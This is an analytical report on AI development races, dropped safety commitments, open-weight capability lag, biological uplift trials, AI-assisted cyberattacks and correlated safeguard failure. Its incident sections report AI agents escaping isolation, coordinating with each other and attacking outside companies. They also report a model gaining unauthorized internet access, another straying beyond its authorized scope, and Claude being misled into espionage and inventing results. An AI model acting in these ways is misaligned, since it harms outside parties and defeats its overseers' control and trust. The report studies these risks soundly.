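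That belief depends on what they call transparency and trust. If a firm finds out quickly that its rival has stopped, it can stop as well, so whoever stops first loses little. If firms find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In a simplified version of the model, this always happens when trust is too low, meaning each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a type that never stops. More transparency does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

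So transparency often makes a race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms learn whether a rival has stopped. Knowledge made the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model because teams learned who was ahead, and the leader then knew how much safety it had to give up. An inspector could confirm that a company has halted a training run without revealing how good its models are.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such games. Participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but accumulated risk. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. This fits Armstrong's model, where weaker teams that know their own capability take more risks. But participants who took risks endangered only themselves, whereas a company that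 leaks a dangerous model also endangers others.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented recent case of a developer loosening a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. The policy included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

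Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) divided its plans into measures it will take regardless of what other companies do and measures it recommends for the whole industry.

The company gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time slower studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. And some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report from the research organization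 RAND that described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Only some of this has to do with rivals. A company with no competitors would also struggle to interpret biology tests and to keep out the best state hackers. But if nobody else were building such models, a company that couldn't meet a security standard would have a reason to wait. It has a reason to drop its promise to wait when waiting would let somebody else get ahead. Competition therefore probably explains part of the decision, though we can't tell how much from Anthropic's statement, and the company had every reason to present its decision well.

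People also disagree about how firm the old pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone at Anthropic, says that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not keep similar commitments. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the company for giving up hard commitments, but thought it better to do so openly than to break them quietly later.

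A company can also give up a promise without giving up a safeguard. Anthropic says that it introduced its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse at reasonable cost, and the new policy did not withdraw them. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. But outsiders lost a reason to expect the company to pause when doing so would be expensive.

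### Clauses about rivals, and shorter tests

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on other companies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

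Such a clause allows a company to lower its safeguards but does not require it to, and there are sensible reasons for including one. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, restricting it in one more product may protect few people. A company might also refuse to make any commitment without a way out. The danger is that, under these clauses, if one company lowers its safeguards, others may lower theirs, which gives the first an excuse to lower its own further. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process as one way teams might reach their equilibrium, with each reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

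Shorter testing would be more direct evidence that competition changes what companies do. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous capabilities, down from several months. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the number of days which matters more. A count of the dangerous capabilities that testers missed would be more informative.

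Competition can also limit what outsiders can check. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot of the report because the details were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The second reason concerns safety, but both reasons apply only because rivals would use the information.

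### What can make safety pay

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a similar argument in 2019. Customers may avoid products they consider unsafe, courts may make developers pay for the harm their products cause, and regulators may penalize carelessness. If these incentives are strong enough, careful companies do better than careless ones.

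Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls competition that strengthens safeguards a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but the public record is consistent with it. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later began to require something similar. Anthropic claims some of the credit, but the other companies might have written such policies anyway, since they faced many of the same pressures from governments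 and the public.

Liability only partly discourages companies from risking a catastrophe. A company can't pay more than it owns, so damages beyond that point give it no further reason to be careful. After a leak, a court would also have to connect the company's carelessness to what the thief did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees because the incentives do not line up.

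Unlike reputation, regulation can apply to every competitor in a country at once. A safety rule that delays all of them by a month doesn't change which of them is ahead. But *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments* found that very effective punishment of unsafe developers could suppress useful innovation when the risk was low, so rewarding safe developers seemed the better choice when nobody knew the level of risk.

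Customers do not always reward caution. In *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Hornstein reported that some startups were unsettled when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down. A business that builds its product on someone else's model may want the next version quickly and be little affected by a catastrophe that harms others.

### The incidents of July 2026 and the pauses that followed

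In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack was minimal.

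Competition does not always override caution. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that a swarm of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage, and that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

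Later that month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because one of them had bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Anthropic went further at the end of November, putting off the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help build more capable ones. Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

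Some of the time went into security, which a race is supposed to erode. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. He also said the company was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, he said.

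*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule. The company had gone public eleven days before the announcement, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though the blogger concedes that index fund purchases may explain some of the rise. He still believes the company did delay something, because it had already mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is a small example of liability making a safety claim more credible.

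A delay of at least six weeks is modest evidence against the claim that competition prevents caution. The companies that slowed down were among the leaders, which can accept a delay more easily than a company struggling to catch up. They also acted after highly public failures, whereas a gradual weakening of security might never produce an event that anyone feels obliged to respond to. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed over a year doesn't show that the September appeal failed, because METR was still making its assessment when Amodei published the appeal.

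### Whether slowing down hands the lead to someone worse

A company that slows down may let a less careful one win. In one case of Armstrong's model, with µ = 1, two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. Both have a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If one team raises its safety level to 1, the maximum, and the other doesn't react, the careful team wins only one race in eight, but the risk still falls to 44%.

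If the rival's safety level is only 0.2 and the more careful team stays at 0.5, the risk is 73%. If the careful team moves to total safety, it wins only 2% of races and the risk rises to 78%. Unilateral caution therefore lowers the risk when the rival is equally careful but raises it when the rival is much more reckless. People who disagree about slowing down largely disagree about who is in second place, how far behind that competitor is, and how it would respond.

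Amodei's view on this has changed. In January 2026, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI development was untenable, because authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones held back. By September, he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without sacrificing the United States' lead. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

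Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that the US lead over China matters but draws a different conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

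Amodei says that the leading company has more power to pull others towards better practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into both the safety race and the capability race, which does more harm than good if the best safety practices are still inadequate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly that a country that races to build artificial general intelligence makes its opponents more likely to race. If this is right, assuming that a rival's behaviour stays fixed understates the benefit of slowing down.

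### Whether talk of a race makes one more likely

A country or company can also provoke its rivals by what it says. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages others to see themselves as competitors and makes cooperation harder.

Whether words could have this effect depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so its beliefs about the other make no difference. *Against racing to AGI* attributes this view to supporters of racing and disputes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm in enough danger would rather stop if its rival also stops. They quote a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors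 would pause too. He answered, "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

If these answers were sincere, each company's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Repeated claims that a rival will never stop could then become self-fulfilling, by reducing trust until no one is willing to stop first. But the claims might also be true, and then keeping quiet about them would leave the careful side unprepared. It is hard to get evidence on whether such claims cause races, because people talk most about a race when there are already signs of one.

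## How weaker safeguards can help malicious users

A developer's cuts to security or testing contribute to misuse only if someone gains access to a model they couldn't otherwise have used, and the model makes their attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. In the invented race, the 32% chance of a leak after a security cut represented access, and the 4% chance of catastrophe after a leak represented harm. The public evidence is much better on access than on harm, and the two are easy to confuse.

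### Routes to access

Developers of closed models keep the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, on computers they control. Customers can only send requests, so developers can watch for abuse and ban accounts. They can't do either if a thief copies the weights. In the report that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause pledge, RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. A state could therefore plausibly steal the weights even from a careful company, and weaker security may make little difference to such an attacker. It probably helps criminals more, because they have less money and skill. Amodei's count of more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities at Anthropic doesn't show how exposed the weights were, because it doesn't specify how many of those flaws could have given an intruder access to them.

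Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Both companies publish models that anyone can download, so if the accusation is true, weak controls on a hosted model can help produce another model whose use nobody can restrict. However, Anthropic competes with both companies, so its accusation alone is not strong evidence.

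An attacker doesn't need to steal a model if the developer releases it with weak protections against misuse. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and monitoring of accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The bans confirm that people try to misuse hosted models and that the company catches some of them. Estimating the effect of weaker protections would also require knowing how many such accounts it missed.

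Developers can also publish a model's weights themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their safeguards barely slowed its cyber evaluations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards and run private copies that nobody monitors, and that the developer can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

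Weaker safeguards can also help malicious users by giving them a dangerous capability sooner. Even if the capability will spread eventually, defenders may be able to fix the weaknesses it exploits before attackers get it. A developer that releases a model early, or fails to keep it secure, leaves defenders less time to do this.

### How many months defenders have

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the time available. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

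In July, AISI estimated the lag for cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technical non-expert to ones that require deep expertise, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In the one it describes in most detail, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

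| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Cyber capability | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, whereas AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. Epoch's cyber estimate concerns a later model, GLM-5.3, and uses a different set of tests. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, points out that the choice of tests matters a lot, and that standard evaluations give models only simple tools, while some models are trained to work inside more elaborate coding software.

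A lag in test scores is also only a rough measure of preparation time. AISI's simulated networks lacked active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. But the tests may understate what open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, and an attacker might. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

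### What a theft adds when an open model is on its way

The lag also limits how much harm a theft can add. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months, the theft gives an attacker at most a four-month head start.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe with a new frontier model, and no chance without it. If they steal the model on the day of release and an open-weight equivalent comes out four months later, the theft adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the equivalent takes ten months, the theft adds about 1 point. If it takes four months but the attackers steal the model three months after release, the theft adds only 0.1. So the sooner an open-weight equivalent comes out, the less risk a developer's own security can prevent. An earlier open-weight release doesn't make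 the public any safer, because people then face the same danger from that model.

The delay helps most if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose four months of preparation would cut the monthly risk from 0.1% to 0.02%. Over the year after release, attackers who had the model from the start would pose a risk of about 0.56%, mostly from the period before the defences were ready. Attackers who had to wait four months would pose a risk of 0.16%. If defenders did nothing, the risks would be 1.2% and 0.8%. The wait removes more than 70% of the year's risk when defenders prepare, but only a third when they don't.

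This reasoning applies only to capabilities that open models reach. If open models fall further behind in some dangerous area, the theft of a company's more capable model matters more. A thief who keeps access to the company's systems can also steal its next model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of this assumes that a model helps an attacker. Researchers call this help "uplift", the increase in a person's ability to do a task from having an AI system. Uplift could most obviously lead to mass death in biology, where models score highly on benchmarks. A researcher on the main laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. He wanted to know whether novices could use such answers to do laboratory work.

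*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

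The five tasks together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes, so its estimate of the effect is imprecise. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

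Forecasters had also expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report predicted rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

The group with models did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached the step in 21 of them. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had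 finished, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had registered in advance. These results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, and that a very large effect is unlikely.

The trial is relevant to weak safeguards because the models ran without their safety classifiers. It was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through to the end. But they couldn't study between sessions, though a determined attacker would. Many of those with models also made limited use of them, and about 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

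### Why newer models might help more

The strongest model in the trial was probably GPT-5, which participants received only in the last weeks. By April 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. The difference is not statistically significant, but anyone can now probably download a model about as capable, in general, as the best one in the trial.

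Whether this matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing laboratory work, then improving the written advice might not have helped. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It studied the DNA task, which begins with a choice that requires only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models made that choice correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which looks like a lack of practical skill.

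However, many of the 56 had requested a mix of correct and incorrect materials, and had then used the incorrect ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 finished, so the success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41%. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might still have failed with correct advice. Even so, the finding weakens the claim that practical skill was the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Nobody repeated the laboratory work with the newer models, so this is evidence only about the quality of the advice.

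Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier to misuse than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which helps them judge how hard the techniques are but doesn't show how often an untrained person would succeed.

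Results on computer tasks are much less ambiguous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts, despite the models' safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of tasks. It contrasts this with Hong's result and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The two results are compatible because a model can greatly improve one stage of a project but barely improve the whole if people mostly fail at another stage.

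In November 2026, before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection tested whether Beam would help a novice more than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift. But the trial was small and involved no laboratory work, one participant's result was an outlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. Such a trial can easily miss a real effect. Reflection is now in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

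Skilled users may also be a greater concern than novices. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, thinks AI amplifies existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, says experts see a more immediate danger in organizations that already have laboratories and trained staff. A trial with beginners can't measure how much such an organization would gain from AI.

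### Attacks that have already happened

Malicious users have already used AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers misled Claude about their purpose and used it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

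The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the labour, not a measure of uplift. State hackers broke into companies long before they had language models, and this well-funded group might have achieved the same intrusions with more people and time. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The clearest gain was that a few people could pursue many targets at once.

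The case is also hard to attribute simply to weak safeguards, because Claude took part despite extensive training to avoid harmful behaviour. But Anthropic could see the activity, ban the accounts over the following ten days and warn the targets, which it could not have done if the group had been running a stolen or open-weight model. Monitoring may therefore reduce harm even when a model fails to refuse.

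Later cases involve less privileged attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop (2026), they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The undergraduates' case provides some support for this, but Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, and it selected the cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse" (quoted by WDBO).

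The same report describes five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. According to Digi24, some of them found ways around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests don't prove harmful intent. In a separate case in India, police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn how to make the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

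Cyberattacks probably came first because the attacker can do everything on a computer. The attacker loses little from a failed attempt and sees the result at once, so a person or a program can correct the model's mistakes and try again. Laboratory work is slower, and a mistake can take weeks to discover.

None of the documented attacks came close to a catastrophe, and the evidence gets thinner towards the end of the chain:

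| Link | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Users get past the protections of a hosted model | Observed | Observed, but the users' aims are uncertain |
| The model helps with part of the work | Observed in real intrusions | Observed on computer tasks; small and uncertain in the laboratory |
| An attack succeeds that would have failed without the model | Inferred from the speed and scale of the attacks | Inferred from tests of advice and skill |
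| A weaker safeguard leads to mass death | No direct test | No direct test |

No ethical experiment could test the last link, so any number for it has to come from judgement or from a model built on the earlier links. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. The article rightly distinguishes this present fact from a possible future risk.

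### Whether open access helps defenders more

Critics of restrictions reply that defenders need these models too. Anthropic argues that the abilities that let attackers misuse Claude also make it valuable for defence, and its investigators used Claude heavily to analyse the espionage campaign. Open weights add some advantages, which according to AISI include private use without sending data back to the developer, adaptation to particular tasks, a model that the provider can't change or withdraw, and safety research that requires access to the weights. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company could still use an open model to check its own systems.

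Low prices also help criminals as much as they help small organizations that want to test their defences. In AISI's network tests, a run of 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. When a model finds a software flaw, the developer can fix it, but every user then has to install the fix, and an attacker needs only one who hasn't. Defenders are worse off in biology, because vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates. Open access to a model that could design both a pathogen and a vaccine would therefore probably help attackers more.

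A developer can also give defenders access without giving it to everyone. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its models, and describes RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough and that governments need to combine limits on access with screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Trusted access suits a national laboratory better than a small company or a poorer country, which may never be approved. Their only option may be an open model a few months behind the frontier.

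The case for publishing weights is strongest when a model adds little to what attackers can already download. Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 follows this logic. But small additions can add up to a large one. If each new open model helped attackers 10% more than the last, every release would look harmless beside its predecessor, yet ten releases would multiply the help by about 2.6. A developer can detect this growth by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet alone.

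### Misuse can grow without a race

Misuse can increase even if safeguards don't weaken. If a company without rivals kept its protections the same and built a better model, anyone who got past those protections would have a better tool. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year.

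General progress in AI can also make tools usable by people who previously found them too difficult. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents that write software make specialized biology models more accessible to novices and let experts test many more designs. The agents could also help people remove the safeguards from those models. A coding agent released with good intentions and sound safeguards of its own could therefore weaken the safeguards on another developer's model.

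A rise in reported attacks is therefore poor evidence about a race, because it could come from better models, more users or better detection by companies. Protections can also improve as models do. Anthropic, for example, says it has added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could be used to make weapons.

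## How failures combine through shared causes, lost backups and feedback

Most failures stay small because something else limits the damage, such as a second safeguard or another supplier. But two failures together can do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. This can happen if one cause disables several safeguards, if one failure removes the backup for another, or if a harm strengthens its own cause. The evidence on shared causes comes mainly from nuclear engineering, and the evidence on lost backups comes from a simulation of a national economy. The evidence on feedback consists of some simple arithmetic and very little measurement.

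### Why three safeguards can be little better than one

Suppose an AI agent tries to break out of a test and attack an outside company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Testing before the run might reveal that the model tends to do this. Security might stop the agent from reaching the internet, and monitoring might let staff notice the attempt and end it. The attack succeeds only if all three safeguards fail. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

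Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that its value depends on how correlated the safeguards' failures are. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, the chance would be 10%, and nine of them would add no protection.

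Real safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes. The beta-factor model, a standard tool of reliability engineering, describes the middle ground with one number. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, splits the failure probability Q of each component into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone. The second covers common-cause failures, in which one condition disables the whole group. With three safeguards, the chance that all fail is therefore about

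βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

If Q is 10% and a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. That is nearly eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent. Auditing the safeguards one by one would not reveal the difference, because each still fails 10% of the time.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if β = 0.1 |
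|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

The common cause disables everything 1% of the time, so adding more safeguards of the same kind can't bring the risk below 1%. Halving β would cut the risk with three safeguards from 1.1% to 0.6%. Alternatively, adding a fourth safeguard that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 0.5%. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the others.

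The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. The NRC's risk models instead use alpha factors, which are the shares of recorded failure events that disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If a developer had records of 40 incidents, of which 34 involved one failed safeguard, four involved two and two involved all three, the alpha factors would be 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The NRC's formula would then give a 0.7% chance that all three fail. The NRC still considers the beta-factor model useful where information about common causes is scarce, as it is for AI safeguards.

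### How a deadline could weaken everything at once

A launch deadline could weaken testing, security and monitoring at the same time. Managers may give testers fewer days, engineers may postpone fixing known vulnerabilities, and the people who normally review alerts may be busy with the launch. None of these failures causes another, so correcting one leaves the other two in place.

A deadline may make each safeguard more likely to fail, whereas the common cause in the beta-factor model switches safeguards off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each safeguard fails 5% of the time without a deadline and 55% of the time with one, and that the failures are otherwise independent. The chance that all three fail rises from 0.0125% to 16.6%. Each safeguard is 11 times as likely to fail, so a joint failure is 11³, or 1,331, times as likely.

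If the deadline had weakened only one safeguard, the risk would have risen by 0.125 percentage points. An analyst who studied the three effects separately and added them up would predict a rise of 0.375 points, but the actual rise is 16.6 points, about 44 times as much.

Brief periods of severe pressure can matter more than longer periods of mild pressure. One developer might rush a tenth of its releases so badly that each safeguard's failure rate rises from 5% to 55%. Another might rush half of its releases, but only enough to raise the rate from 5% to 15%. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time on average at both developers, but all three safeguards fail together in 1.7% of the first developer's releases and in less than 0.2% of the second's. To tell the two developers apart, an auditor would need to know when the failures happened as well as how many there were.

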